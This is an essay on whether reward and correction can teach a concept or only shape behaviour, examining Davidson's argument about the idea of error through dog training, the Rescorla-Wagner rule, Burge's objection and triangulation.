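# Whether reward and correction can teach a concept or only change behaviour

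## What is being asked when we ask whether reward can teach a concept?

Conditioning changes behaviour by pairing events, or by making reward or punishment depend on what a learner does. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs in the early 1900s, and parents and animal trainers relied on it long before that. Philosophers disagree about how much it can do. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of mind and language, held that reward and correction, however well they work, do not teach a learner the difference between correct and incorrect behaviour. Others think trained responses can amount to understanding or develop into it. The dispute began with animals and small children and now extends to AI systems, many of which developers train by a form of reward.

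A dog's owner wants it to stay off the sofa. Whenever the dog climbs up, the owner says "no" sharply and lifts it down. When it lies on its mat, the owner gives it a biscuit. After some weeks the dog stays off the sofa, and at least three things might now be true of it.

A dog's behaviour can fit a standard without any training. A standard determines whether behaviour is correct, which is different from whether it is usual or rewarded. If the owner's standard is that the dog keeps off the sofa, a dog that stays off because it dislikes the feel of leather fits that standard as well as a trained dog does, and so does an animal that can't get onto the sofa at all.

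The trained dog differs from the goldfish in how its behaviour came about. It keeps off because its owner applied the standard during training, deciding each time what deserved a "no" and what deserved a biscuit. Plonsky (2014), in *Basic Dog Training Concepts*, likewise starts from the trainer's need for a "criterion", a definition of the wanted behaviour clear enough that people can easily agree on it. The criterion explains what the dog does, because the trainer rewards and scolds according to it, but the dog itself doesn't need any view of it.

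Or the dog might recognise the standard. It would then think that being on the sofa is wrong, as well as expecting trouble there, and if it woke up on the cushions it could think that it had made a mistake. This would be a concept of error, which means the learner itself grasps that it can be mistaken. Without that concept, only an observer calls its response a mistake. A dog that had learned only that sofa plus owner means shouting would slink off the sofa when it heard the key in the door. Owners often believe that a dog that does this, looking guilty, knows it has done wrong, but it may only expect shouting.

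We can call these fit, trained fit and recognition. Nobody denies that reward can produce trained fit. The dispute is over recognition, and it involves concepts because of how Davidson used that word. For him, a creature has a concept when it can judge that something is of a kind and understand that the judgement may be wrong. Discrimination, such as telling sofas from armchairs, is not enough. It means responding differently to different kinds of thing, whether or not the creature has any idea of those kinds. Many psychologists who study animals use "concept" more broadly, for a discrimination that carries over to new examples, so some of the disagreement is about the word, but some is about whether the dog can think itself mistaken.

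### What conditioning does

In classical conditioning, also called Pavlovian, one event signals another, whatever the animal does. A tone regularly comes before food, and the dog begins to salivate at the tone. In operant conditioning, the consequence depends on what the animal does, as when the dog gets a biscuit for lying on the mat. The sofa training mixes the two, since the word "no" works partly because it regularly comes just before the dog is lifted down. In discrimination training, an act is rewarded only in the presence of one kind of thing. A pigeon gets grain for pecking at photographs that contain trees and nothing for pecking at the rest, until it pecks mostly at the photographs with trees.

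Rescorla, in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), wrote that "almost everything" was wrong with the textbook accounts of conditioning. Those accounts are versions of an old and still popular view, that each pairing strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response until the animal has a new reflex. If that view were right, the question of whether reward can teach a concept would be largely settled, because a reflex is not a judgement about anything.

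His simplest evidence comes from experiments in which rats hear a two-minute tone from time to time and get brief, mild shocks through the floor. For one group, shocks are as likely without the tone as with it. For another, the experimenter leaves out every shock that would have come outside the tone. Both groups get the same pairings of tone and shock, but only the second learns to fear the tone, so pairing is not sufficient for learning. It isn't necessary either, because if the experimenter leaves out only the shocks that would have come during the tone, the rats learn that the tone means no shock. Across many such experiments, the more the tone changed the chance of a shock, the more the animals learned.

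Leon Kamin's 1968 "blocking" experiments support the same conclusion. One group of animals first learned that a light signals a shock. Then that group and a second one without this training received the light and a tone together, followed by the shock. The second group learned about the tone, but the first learned very little about it, because the tone added no information about the shock beyond what the light already gave.

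Rescorla and Allan Wagner had put this into a formula in 1972. Let V be the strength of the association between a stimulus and an outcome. On each trial,

change in V = αβ(λ − total V)

Here α depends on how noticeable the stimulus is and β on the outcome; together they set the speed of learning. λ is the most association the outcome can support, and drops to zero when the outcome fails to come. Total V is the summed strength of every stimulus present. With αβ = 0.2, λ = 1 and a single stimulus that starts from nothing, three trials go like this:

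| Trial | V before | λ − total V | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

The steps shrink because less remains to learn. Blocking occurs because the rule depends on the gap between λ and the total strength of all the stimuli present. If the light already stands at 1, that gap is zero when light and tone appear together, so the tone gains nothing. Without the earlier training, both would gain 0.2 on the first joint trial. The rule also covers the tone that means no shock, if the cage itself counts as a stimulus. If shocks have brought the cage's strength to 0.5 and the tone then sounds without a shock, λ is 0, the change is 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1, and the tone's strength falls from 0 to −0.1.

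Rescorla describes this as an error-correction rule and says, as shorthand, that animals learn only when they are "surprised". The rule doesn't require a conditioned animal to have a concept of error, because the error in the formula is a difference between two quantities. V can climb from 0.2 to 0.36 in an animal with no idea that it was ever wrong. Rescorla notes that the rule is virtually identical to the "delta rule" in connectionist models, which are simulated networks of simple connected units, and a programmer can run the delta rule without supposing that the network finds anything surprising.

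Newer work does support the view that conditioning leaves an animal with representations of things, as well as responses. Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, reviews a demonstration by Kerfoot and colleagues. Rats learned that a tone came before sugar solution. Later, with no tone sounding, the experimenters gave some of them the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Then all the rats heard the tone and got plain water. The rats that had been given sugar with lithium chloride made the mouth movements rats make at a nasty taste, while rats with the same tone training but no aversion to sugar licked as if tasting something sweet. The tone had never been paired with illness, so if the rats had learned only a response to the tone, that response should not have changed. The tone seems to have brought sugar to mind, or done whatever the equivalent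 is in a rat. Delamater doubts that reasoning is needed to explain such results, and expects that networks of associations can produce behaviour that only looks like inference.

This answers one weak argument against the trained dog, that it is a bundle of reflexes, but it doesn't show that the dog recognises that the sofa is off limits. Rescorla likes to compare the conditioned animal to a scientist looking for the cause of something, though he presents the comparison as a way for students to remember the facts. Even if the dog does everything the comparison suggests, it has learned only about what happens: that climbing on the sofa leads to scolding, roughly how reliably it does, and when the pattern changes. The sofa is still off limits when the owner is out and no scolding follows, and a dog that had learned only the pattern could not even be mistaken about that.

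### What counts as teaching

The word "teach" also complicates the question. From about 1960, a number of philosophers of education tried to distinguish teaching from other ways of changing people, including conditioning. Israel Scheffler defined teaching as the attempt to bring about learning within certain "restrictions of manner", which require the teacher to give honest reasons and leave the pupil free to judge them. He contrasted this with conditioning, which, like propaganda and indoctrination, aims to modify a person while avoiding "a genuine engagement of his judgment" (quoted in Bennett, 1976, *Teaching as Communication*).

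Thomas Green drew finer lines. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, reports that Green put the ways of shaping conduct in a series that runs from training through conditioning to intimidation and physical threat. A matching series for belief runs from instruction through indoctrination to propaganda and lying. Training and instruction fall inside what Green called the "region of intelligence", the part of the series central to teaching, while conditioning and indoctrination lie at its edge. Burtt adds that conditioned people don't notice what has happened to them. Someone who gives in to a threat knows about the threat, whereas conditioned behaviour feels natural. (In psychology, by contrast, "conditioning" is just the name of a procedure and of the learning it produces. It implies nothing about how intelligent the result is.)

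If Scheffler is right about the word "teach", reward cannot teach a concept, simply because giving a biscuit is not giving a reason. His restriction concerns the teacher's manner and leaves open what state the learner ends up in. *Thoughts On Conceptual Analyses of Teaching* (Kilbourn, 1982) sets Paul Hirst's analysis, which focuses on the learner's state, beside a rival one by Paul Komisar. For Hirst, an indoctrinated pupil holds a belief unshakably and an instructed pupil holds it rationally, even if the two lessons looked alike. Komisar objected that we can often tell during a lesson whether somebody is teaching, without waiting to see how the pupil turns out. That may be a fair point about the word, but Hirst's approach is better for the case of the dog and the sofa, since two learners could receive the same biscuits and scoldings and end up in different states.

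Teaching in Scheffler's restricted sense also requires a pupil who already has concepts to weigh reasons with, so nobody could get their first concepts from it. If infants start with no concepts, they must acquire them some other way, and training is an obvious candidate.

Kilbourn separates an "intent" sense of "teach" from a "success" sense. Fisher and Tallant (2023), in *Teaching and knowledge*, illustrate the difference with Sally, who carefully gives Bob swimming lessons week after week while he keeps sinking. Sally was teaching Bob, but she never taught him to swim. The question of whether reward can teach a concept uses the success sense. Fisher and Tallant also argue against David Bakhurst, who on their reading holds that to teach someone is to impart knowledge. They point out that many chemistry teachers teach Niels Bohr's picture of the atom, with electrons circling the nucleus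 like planets, although the picture is false. A pupil who has learned it doesn't know how electrons behave, but she can wonder whether the picture is true, and when a later teacher tells her that it isn't, she understands what she got wrong. On Davidson's use of "concept", this gives her a better claim to having one than a dog that has never set foot on the sofa, if the dog cannot entertain the thought that it might be mistaken.

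### Four questions in one

"Can reward teach a concept?" can still mean any of four things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

1. Sufficiency: is reward alone enough? Suppose training has produced trained fit, as reliable as you like. Does it follow that the learner has the concept, whatever kind of learner it is?
2. First step: is training necessary before anything else can happen? Perhaps a learner must first pick up a stock of dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain conditions, and can only then come to have concepts.
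3. Cause: can reward bring a concept about in a suitable learner, given whatever else that learner has by way of brain, company or language?
4. Evidence: when we see well-trained behaviour, how strongly does it support the claim that a concept lies behind it?

A single learner who has the behaviour but lacks the concept would refute sufficiency. That learner would not refute the first-step claim, which is only that training comes early and cannot be skipped. Refuting that claim would take someone who acquired concepts without any training. Davidson's argument bears most directly on sufficiency, and a philosopher could accept all of it and still believe that every child starts with training.

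Whether reward can cause a learner to acquire a concept is easily confused with whether reward is enough by itself. Striking a match causes a flame when there is oxygen, even though striking alone is not enough and produces no flame in a vacuum. Correction might likewise teach a concept to a child who calls a cat a dog, but not to a pigeon. If a "suitable" learner just means one that would end up with the concept, however, it is trivial to say that reward can produce concepts in suitable learners. Anyone who answers yes therefore needs to explain what makes a learner suitable without referring to having the concept.

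Whether reward produced a concept is a separate question from whether an observer can tell that the learner has it. An adult in a laboratory who learns to sort odd shapes, guided only by the words "right" and "wrong", may show that she grasps the category and understands her earlier mistakes, but she had the idea of a mistake before the experiment began. Reward might also have given a dog the idea that the sofa is forbidden without our being able to tell, because a dog without the idea would behave in the same way. Behaviour is evidence of a concept only to the extent that a learner without it would have behaved differently. For the sofa, that means looking for situations in which the two dogs should behave differently, such as a long period without scolding. A dog that had only learned to expect scolding should gradually return to the sofa. Even then, a habit that fades slowly could be mistaken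 for respect for the rule.

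## Why does Davidson hold that reward and correction do not teach the difference between correct and incorrect?

However reliably a trained dog stays off the sofa, Davidson's view is that reward and correction, on their own, give us no reason to suppose that it thinks the sofa is forbidden. He made the point in many essays from the early 1980s on, usually on the way to a larger claim, that only creatures who communicate with each other can think. A reader has to collect the steps from several places. Put together, they run like this:

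1. To have a concept is to be able to judge that things fall under it.
2. To judge is to understand that the judgement may be wrong.
3. Reward and punishment, by themselves, produce dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain things.
4. A creature can have such a disposition, however reliable, without any idea of being wrong.
5. So reward and punishment do not by themselves give a creature the idea of being wrong.
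6. So they do not by themselves give it a concept.

The steps support only the claim that successful training doesn't by itself guarantee that a creature has the idea of being wrong. They leave open whether some trained creatures acquire that idea with the help of something besides the training.

Step 5, about correct and incorrect, rests on premises 3 and 4, while step 6 also needs premises 1 and 2. A critic who rejects only premise 2 could therefore hold that the octopus has concepts, but would still have to accept that reward had not taught it what a mistake is.

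### Mistakes that only an onlooker sees

Most of Davidson's examples support premise 4. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of essays, Davidson (2004) imagines an engineer designing a robot to survive among enemies and bad weather. The engineer gives it limbs, sensors, defences, ways of finding energy and a capacity to learn. The robot will sometimes do the wrong thing, but its actions are wrong only relative to the purpose for which the engineer built it. None of this equipment, including the capacity to learn, gives the robot the idea of a mistake, and without that idea it has no notion of a difference between how things seem and how they are. Davidson thinks that a creature can learn how to act, even in complicated routines, without learning that anything is the case.

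An earthworm that eats poison is a natural version of the robot. On Davidson's account, the worm has not mistaken the poison for food, because it never classed the poison as edible. The poison just triggered its eating. He adds that a creature that can learn to avoid certain foods does not, for that reason alone, have the concepts of edible and inedible. The rats that learned to dislike sugar in the experiment Delamater reviews would be creatures of this sort, even if the tone did bring sugar to mind. Davidson writes that a creature could even build up a map of its surroundings without having the idea that it was a map and so might be wrong.

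Experimenters can train octopuses to respond differently to the letters V and W. Suppose that an octopus has learned to choose the W, and one day it chooses the V and misses a meal. Davidson allows us to call this an error, but he asks what grounds we have for thinking that the octopus misapplied our concept. Perhaps it never sorted the shapes as we do. If it had learned to approach anything with a point at the bottom, then choosing the V was consistent with what it had learned, and whatever it does next will also fit some grouping. (The American philosopher Saul Kripke posed a famous puzzle about which grouping a run of past responses picks out.) In Davidson's words, "the judgment of resemblance is ours". Missing the meal may well change what the octopus does next time, but it can do that even if the octopus has no opinion about which letter it saw.

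In the last of these cases, Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, supposes that somebody trains a mouse with the right sort of vocal cords to say "cheese". The word would have no meaning when the mouse uttered it, and the mouse would not understand what it had "said". For Davidson, producing the right word is no closer to judging than a pigeon's pecking at the right picture, because a word is just another response until it has a place among many other words and thoughts. He adds that infants utter their first words in the same way, and that they would never come to have a language if they didn't.

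The robot's dispositions came from engineering, the worm's from evolution, and the octopus's and the mouse's from training, but these differences don't affect the argument. In *Externalisms*, the paper that opened a 1996 conference on his work, Davidson discusses a child who has the habit of saying "table" when there is a table about. He says the child might have had that disposition without any training or learning. If a creature could be born with exactly the habit that training instils, then having the habit can't amount to knowing that one might be wrong.

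That is a good argument about the habit but a weaker one about the training, because a child who has been corrected a hundred times may have learned more than the use of "table" that the trainer meant to teach. So Davidson needs to explain what is missing from correction itself.

### What punishment adds

Davidson explains this while discussing a suggestion that Kripke drew from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, roughly that a person uses a word correctly when she goes on using it as other people do. Davidson asks why she ought to go on as they do. All the sunflowers in a field turn together to face the sun, but none of them is following a rule, so agreement alone doesn't make anything correct. Other people can punish her when she uses the word differently, but Davidson replies that fear of punishment can't by itself give her the idea that anything is wrong with her action except that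 other people don't like it.

The same goes for the dog. Climbing on the sofa becomes something that makes the owner shout, which is a fact about the owner. A prisoner can learn exactly what sets off a bad-tempered guard, and carefully avoid it, without thinking that any of it is wrong. Harsher or more consistent punishment would make him more careful, but it would not bring him any closer to thinking that he had done wrong.

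Near the end of the paper, Davidson writes that neither punishing nor correcting what the teacher sees as error is enough to teach the difference between correct and incorrect, because a learner who goes on exactly as the teacher does may still lack "the awareness of the possibility of error". A frown corrects a learner only if she already thinks of what she did as something that can be wrong. Otherwise, it is just another event that follows some responses and not others.

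In Davidson's account of first lessons, a teacher points at cows and says "cow", and some of the cows are fakes that the teacher has taken for real ones. By the community's standard the lesson contains mistakes, but the learner can't find them, because the sound is only now acquiring a meaning for her, from whatever the teacher pairs with it. She ends up with a word that covers both cows and fake cows, and she has learned it perfectly well. Davidson says that doubt makes no sense at this stage and that any mistakes must come later. Suppose the teacher then discovers the fakes and starts to frown when the learner calls one a cow. The frowning will narrow her habit equally well whether or not she thinks she was wrong about the earlier fakes.

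Davidson still considers conditioning indispensable. A beginner starts with "simple conditioning of sounds to sights", which leads toward speech and concepts but does not yet amount to either. He therefore accepts that training plays a role in childhood, so citing that role is no objection to him. He says much less about how a learner gets from conditioning to concepts. When the learner goes on differently from the teacher, the idea of error can enter the learner's mind as well as the teacher's, but how this happens is "probably beyond our powers to tell". He does insist on one necessary condition, triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions.

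Davidson also thinks that the difference between habit and understanding can be observed. A child who understands that she can be wrong will sometimes change her answer because the new one fits better with what she has since observed, even if nobody has disagreed with her. She will also begin to explain mistakes. Davidson's examples include "That looks green" and "I thought it was an oasis", which separate how a thing appeared from how it was. A child who calls a bull a cow, hears "no", and says "bull" from then on may have learned only to make a different sound. But if she says she thought it was a cow because the hedge hid half of it, she has understood the "no" as information about the animal.

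On Davidson's account, correction can still help a learner who already has the idea of error. One word can show her which of her judgements was wrong, and she can work out why. But he denies that a series of such words could have given her that idea if they only changed what she was disposed to say.

### Must a judge know that she can be wrong?

Premise 1 is partly a decision about how to use a word, since Davidson says he would like to "reserve" the term "concept" for cases in which it makes sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view. Premise 2 has to be more than a decision about a word, because otherwise step 6 would show only that trained animals lack something Davidson has chosen to name. He means it as a discovery about judgement, and he makes the very strong claim that a creature that doesn't know it can be mistaken is neither right nor wrong about anything.

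Davidson claims only that a person must have the general idea that her beliefs can be false. She can have that idea and still not suspect a particular mistake, as often happens.

Davidson's main reason is that understanding a proposition, the kind of thing a sentence expresses and a person believes or doubts, requires the concept of truth, and with it the idea that a proposition is true or false whatever that person believes. He understands, for example, the proposition that it rained in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912, though he doesn't care whether it did and has no belief either way. He must still know what would have had to happen for the proposition to be true, since otherwise no one could say which proposition he had understood. He argues that he needs the concept of truth to know this.

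The last step needs more support. For the proposition to be true, it would have to have rained in Perth. Somebody who knows what it is for rain to fall on a city knows that condition, and she might know it simply by knowing about rain and cities. Davidson needs her to know also that it is a condition for the truth of something, and the Perth example gives no separate reason to think that she must.

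Davidson also argues that a looser standard would attribute concepts to far too many things. If the ability to tell dry from moist were enough for having those concepts, earthworms would have them, and tomato plants would have the concepts of day and night. This is a fair objection to equating concepts with discrimination. But it doesn't show that a grasp of truth and error comes directly after discrimination, because there may be many stages between them. Davidson himself writes of "a continuum of cases" and sees little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. He also concedes that we have words for describing mindless nature and thought, but lack good ones for whatever comes between them.

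Davidson also argues that having a concept requires knowing how it relates to other concepts. A teacher could easily train a pupil to pick out planets, as the small lights that don't twinkle, without giving the pupil a clear idea of what a planet is. A horse can tell men from other animals, but according to Davidson, having our concept of a man requires knowing, for instance, that fathers are men and that normal adults have thoughts. Training someone to tell one kind of thing from others does not teach this related knowledge.

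Davidson applies the point to a dog in a story by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and most people would agree. But the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oldest tree. He also asks whether the dog can think of anything as a tree if it has no beliefs about trees having leaves, needing water or being able to burn. He finds no way to answer these questions, and concludes that we don't know what belief we were attributing to the dog.

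Perhaps that is only because English is poorly suited to describing what a tree is to a dog. A dog might see the oak as a thing that cats go up, in a way that no English phrase matches. Some people argue that we explain dogs very successfully by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson replies that an ignorant observer could explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong. This shows that a useful explanation needn't be true, but not that this one is false of dogs, whose behaviour, as Davidson himself says, is much richer than a missile's. He admits that these considerations suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

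### The coin that was not there

Davidson gave a more direct argument for premise 2 in "Rational Animals" (1982). The first step is that a creature must have the concept of belief to have a belief, and the second is that it must have language to have that concept. He admits that he does not know how to prove the second step. The first step is the one that bears on training, and his argument for it relies on surprise.

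Davidson imagines that he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. A creature without beliefs might be startled, but it could not be surprised. To be surprised, he must not only change his belief but also be aware of the contrast between the old belief and the new one, and so believe that the old one was false. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief, which brings with it the idea that beliefs can be false. Davidson claims that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind, so anyone who has beliefs has the idea of being wrong.

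Davidson doesn't hold that all thinking is self-conscious, or that whoever thinks something must also think that she thinks it. He is inclined to believe that every case of surprise involves a belief about a false belief, but his argument doesn't require this.

Donald Weiss had described a creature that seems to pass the test without language. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth alone and never meets another creature, while observers watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it out. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces about, then sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal in it and hammers it successfully. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complains that Weiss describes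 the scene in words that assume the conclusion, but he agrees that if Arthur really is surprised, then he has beliefs and reflective thoughts.

Davidson needs a single sense of "surprise" in which every believer can be surprised and surprise requires a thought about one's own beliefs. A loud bang startles people whatever they were expecting. When I reach for a coin and find none, my reaction depends on what I expected, so I am not merely startled. But my attention may be entirely on the pocket. I expected a coin, there isn't one, and I start looking on the floor. If this counts as surprise, it is plausible that every believer can be surprised, but it isn't clear that surprise requires a thought about one's own beliefs. If surprise does require the further thought "I was wrong", it requires the concept of belief, but then we need a reason to think that every believer is capable of surprise.

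The most promising defence is that replacing one state with another is not the same as correcting it. A thermometer whose reading goes from 15 degrees to 18 has not corrected the first reading. When I find my pocket empty, I change my mind only if I treat "there is a coin" and "there is no coin" as rival answers, so that accepting one means giving up the other as false. This establishes that a believer has to be sensitive to conflict between its beliefs, but it doesn't settle the original question of whether that sensitivity has to take the form of a belief about beliefs.

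### Burge's objection

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher who shares Davidson's view that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on what causes them, argues that requirements like premise 2 over-intellectualise the mind, most fully in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguishes the conditions that let a creature represent the world from what the creature itself can represent. Many animals see an object as keeping its size while its image on the retina changes size with distance. Sometimes they get the object's size wrong, as we do in an illusion. This is a mistake because the animal's perception represents one size and the object has another, whatever an onlooker's purposes. The animal doesn't need the concept of error to make such a mistake.

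Davidson contrasts mistakes from an intelligent observer's point of view, like the earthworm's, with mistakes from the creature's own point of view, which the creature can recognise. If Burge is right, Davidson's examples leave out mistakes that are the creature's own but that it cannot recognise, such as misperceptions. This possibility is hard to dismiss because a two-year-old who looks for a toy in the wrong box certainly seems to have a false belief about where it is, whether or not she could think that her belief was false.

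Davidson has a partial defence against the charge. He writes that the awareness that a thought may be false can be there "no matter how inarticulately held", and he lets a creature judge "however implicitly". The child therefore doesn't have to be able to say that she might be wrong, but she still has to grasp it in some way, and Burge objects that she needn't grasp it at all.

A better reply is to ask what makes a response a mistake. Burge holds that a perceptual belief gets its content from its normal cause. Davidson objects that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the Big Bang, and that Burge gives no serious account of error. Suppose an animal responds to fake cows just as it does to real ones. It may be mistaking the fakes for cows, or it may class cows and fakes together, in which case it has got nothing wrong. If nothing about the animal settles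 which it is doing, then its response is again a mistake only by our standards.

Burge's side has a good answer for size. It is very hard to explain how an animal's vision corrects for distance without supposing that it represents the size of the object itself, and the nerve endings can't replace the object in that explanation. The answer is less convincing for cows, because an animal could judge the size and shape of a realistic model cow perfectly without this showing whether it had taken the model for a cow. So Burge seems to be right that creatures can misrepresent some things without any idea of error, which puts premise 2 in serious doubt. Davidson may still be right that classing things under a concept like *cow* takes more than perception supplies.

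Burge's objection does not challenge premises 3 and 4, and if anything it strengthens premise 4. His animals get sizes wrong without any idea that they are wrong. If perception and even belief are possible without the idea of error, a trained dog might have many beliefs about sofas, owners and shouting, and still not have learned from the shouting that it had made a mistake.

### Is the error in a learning rule the learner's error?

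Anyone who argues that reward teaches a creature about its own mistakes has to attack premise 4, and the theory of conditioning seems to offer a way. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the error is the difference between what the animal expects and what happens to it, and the animal's nervous system uses that difference to improve the expectation. This seems to be an error from the creature's own point of view, unlike the earthworm's mistake, which exists only for somebody who knows about poison.

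Davidson can answer that the rat never had an expectation in the full sense, so none was frustrated. He writes that to have an expectation is to admit that it may be faulted, and that nobody can be surprised without already having the idea of objective truth. He concludes that we can't have got that idea from frustrated expectations. But this answer assumes premise 2, and it won't persuade anyone Burge has convinced.

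One better answer, which doesn't assume it, is that the learning rule need not involve recording an error as an error. Once an association has changed, the animal need not keep the old value, let alone treat it as having been false, which is what the person with the empty pocket does. Feedback can correct expectations without any comparison of beliefs. According to a model of fear that Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow proposed in 1980, an animal that expects a shock becomes less sensitive to pain, so a shock that it fully expects affects it less and it learns less from it. A thermostat also works by feedback when it turns the heating down as the room approaches the set temperature. An animal might also remember what it had expected and notice that it was wrong, but the success of the learning rule is no evidence that it does.

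The other answer is that the rule compares an expected outcome with an actual outcome, and neither is the standard of correctness. In the dog example, suppose the sofa is a signal for scolding, with a strength of 0.8 after some weeks of training. The owner then goes away and leaves the dog with a friend who doesn't care where it sleeps. No scolding comes, so λ is 0. With αβ at 0.2, as before, the first visit to the sofa changes the association by 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16, which leaves 0.64. The association falls to 0.512 after the second visit and to about 0.09 after the tenth.

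On the first of those visits the error was large, even though the dog was right to associate the sofa with trouble from its owner. By the tenth visit the error was almost gone, because the dog expected almost exactly what happened. Yet the owner's rule had not changed, and the dog was still breaking it by lying on the sofa.

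## What does Davidson think must be added, and is it enough?

What happens to the dog on the sofa isn't the standard for what it does, so a learner can get the idea of a mistake only from something else. Davidson, crediting Wittgenstein, proposes that only other individuals can give a creature something to check its reactions against. Triangulation, in which two creatures react to an object and to each other, is meant to provide this check.

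Davidson introduced triangulation as a comparison in "Rational Animals". Someone bolted to the ground could see which direction a tree was in, but not how far away it was. If she could walk along a line of known length and look again, she could work out the distance from the line and the two angles. Davidson thought that the idea of how things are, regardless of what anyone believes, also requires two viewpoints, with language as the line between them. Ludwig (2011) points out in *Triangulation Triangulated* that Davidson offered this picture in place of a proof he didn't have. Seven years after "Rational Animals", Davidson described in detail how the two creatures in triangulation interact.

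### Two creatures and a lion

Many animals triangulate in a simple way. Fish in a school react almost instantly to each other's movements. Certain monkeys make different warning sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and the others climb, run or hide when they hear one, perhaps without having seen the threat. Davidson denies that any of this requires beliefs.

Davidson's fullest example comes from the late essay *What Thought Requires*. Two individuals spot a lion, and each hides behind a tree. Each also sees the other hide, so each can connect the lion with the other's reaction. After some repetitions, one sees a lion that the other can't, and hides. The other hides too, because its companion's hiding now works as a conditioned stimulus, like the tone that makes a dog salivate. All of this is still only conditioning. Then both see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way,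 and one of them reacts as it normally would to a gazelle.

The two creatures' reactions to the same animal usually go together, but here they differ, and either creature could notice this. A creature alone has only its own reaction and nothing to compare it with. In a 1999 reply to the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, Davidson called such exceptions "the entering wedge for correction". James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, connects this with a case Føllesdal had put to Davidson, in which a tree hides a rabbit from one of two people.

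Besides making room for error, Davidson wants triangulation to settle what a creature is reacting to. When a dog salivates at a bell, the bell is a cause of its salivating, but so are the vibrations of the air near its ears and the firing of its nerves. The firing of its nerves even seems the best candidate, since the right stimulation would make the dog salivate with no bell in the room. The same problem arises for a child who is rewarded for saying "table" when a table is present. In *The Second Person*, Davidson says that tables seem the natural answer because we respond to tables too, and because her utterances sound alike to us. He pictures one line running from the child towards the table and another from us, which meet at the table rather than at anybody's eyes. He thinks that without a second creature there would be no fact about what she was responding to.

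Whether a creature has made a mistake depends on what it is reacting to. A half-hidden lion in bad light might produce the same pattern of light on the creature's eyes as a gazelle, and the creature might then react as it would to a gazelle. This is a mistake only if the creature is reacting to the animal rather than to the pattern of light, which is the same in both cases.

### Why the triangle isn't enough

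The dog, its owner and the sofa already form a triangle. The owner reacts to the sofa and to the dog being on it, while the dog reacts to the sofa and to the owner's shouting. If triangulation were enough to produce the idea of error, ordinary dog training would give dogs that idea.

Davidson agrees that it isn't sufficient. He says the lion example can't explain how either creature could grasp the idea of error, and only indicates the sort of conditions in which the idea could arise. We can see that one of them has mistaken a lion for a gazelle, but the creature may simply start running when it notices its companion run. In that case, it has made a mistake only from an onlooker's point of view, as the earthworm had.

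Davidson adds that the arrangement must matter to the creatures in it. A child learning "table" partly meets this condition, because she has in effect noticed that her teacher rewards her whenever she makes the right sound. But for Davidson, having the concept of a table means recognising that she, someone like her and the table form the three corners of a triangle in a space they share. To know that the other person is reacting to the same table, she must know that he has the table in mind. Davidson holds that two people can know this about each other only if they communicate. They needn't use the same words, since the last two speakers on earth could understand each other even if one spoke Sherpa and the other English.

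Davidson therefore wants to add to training, besides other people's approval, somebody whom the learner understands and who understands her. He argues only briefly that such mutual understanding requires language, and he calls the remarks containing this argument "hasty". At around nine to twelve months, babies begin to look where adults are looking, so people share objects of attention well before they can talk about them.

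### Cows, bulls and udders

Once a learner has some language, Davidson can describe a test. If she looks at a bull and says, "That's a cow," she may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may use "cow" for cows and bulls alike, in which case she has applied her own concept correctly. Everyone else will disagree with her in either case, so we can't tell from their disagreement which it is. She can't tell from her teacher's "no" whether she has misjudged the animal or uses the word differently. Davidson thinks no observation of how this one sentence is used could settle the matter.

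But suppose she has also learned "That's an udder", and agrees to it when she sees a cow but usually not when she sees a bull. If she treats an udder as a reason for calling something a cow, and the lack of one as a reason against, calling the bull a cow conflicts with her own way of judging. If she sees that the bull has no udder and keeps calling it a cow, she probably has the wider concept.

Davidson mentions only whether the learner agrees to the udder sentence in the right cases, which is too weak a test by itself. A pigeon could presumably learn to peck one key for cattle and another for udders, without either discrimination counting for or against the other. The test works only if the learner takes back "cow" because she notices there is no udder, and if nobody has rewarded her for doing so.

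Davidson thinks the large step is learning to explain errors. Someone who says "That looks green" of a sock in a shop can take it to the window to find out what colour it is. He thinks it becomes clear only at this stage how falsely thinking that a bull is a cow differs from applying "cow" to both bulls and cows.

Saying the right words doesn't prove that a learner has taken this step. A trainer could train a child to say "looks green" under yellow lamps and "is green" in daylight, but that would only be another trained discrimination. It is much better evidence if she uses the idea in a situation she wasn't trained on, for example by predicting that her brother will make the same mistake about the sock.

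### More creatures, more dispositions

Briscoe (2007), in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*, doubts that a second creature can help at all. If a lone creature has no beliefs, only "schmeliefs", which the world causes but which can't be correct or incorrect, then everything a companion says and does just causes more schmeliefs. Davidson himself had compared the senses to messengers in *The Problem of Objectivity*, where he says that if we doubt the first ones, it is no use asking others. On Briscoe's view, the companion is in effect one more messenger.

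He makes a similar point about the mismatch. If one creature hides and the other doesn't, this shows only that their dispositions differ. To call one reaction an error, we have to suppose that it already meant something like "gazelle". But then it is an error because the animal is a lion, and the companion seems irrelevant.

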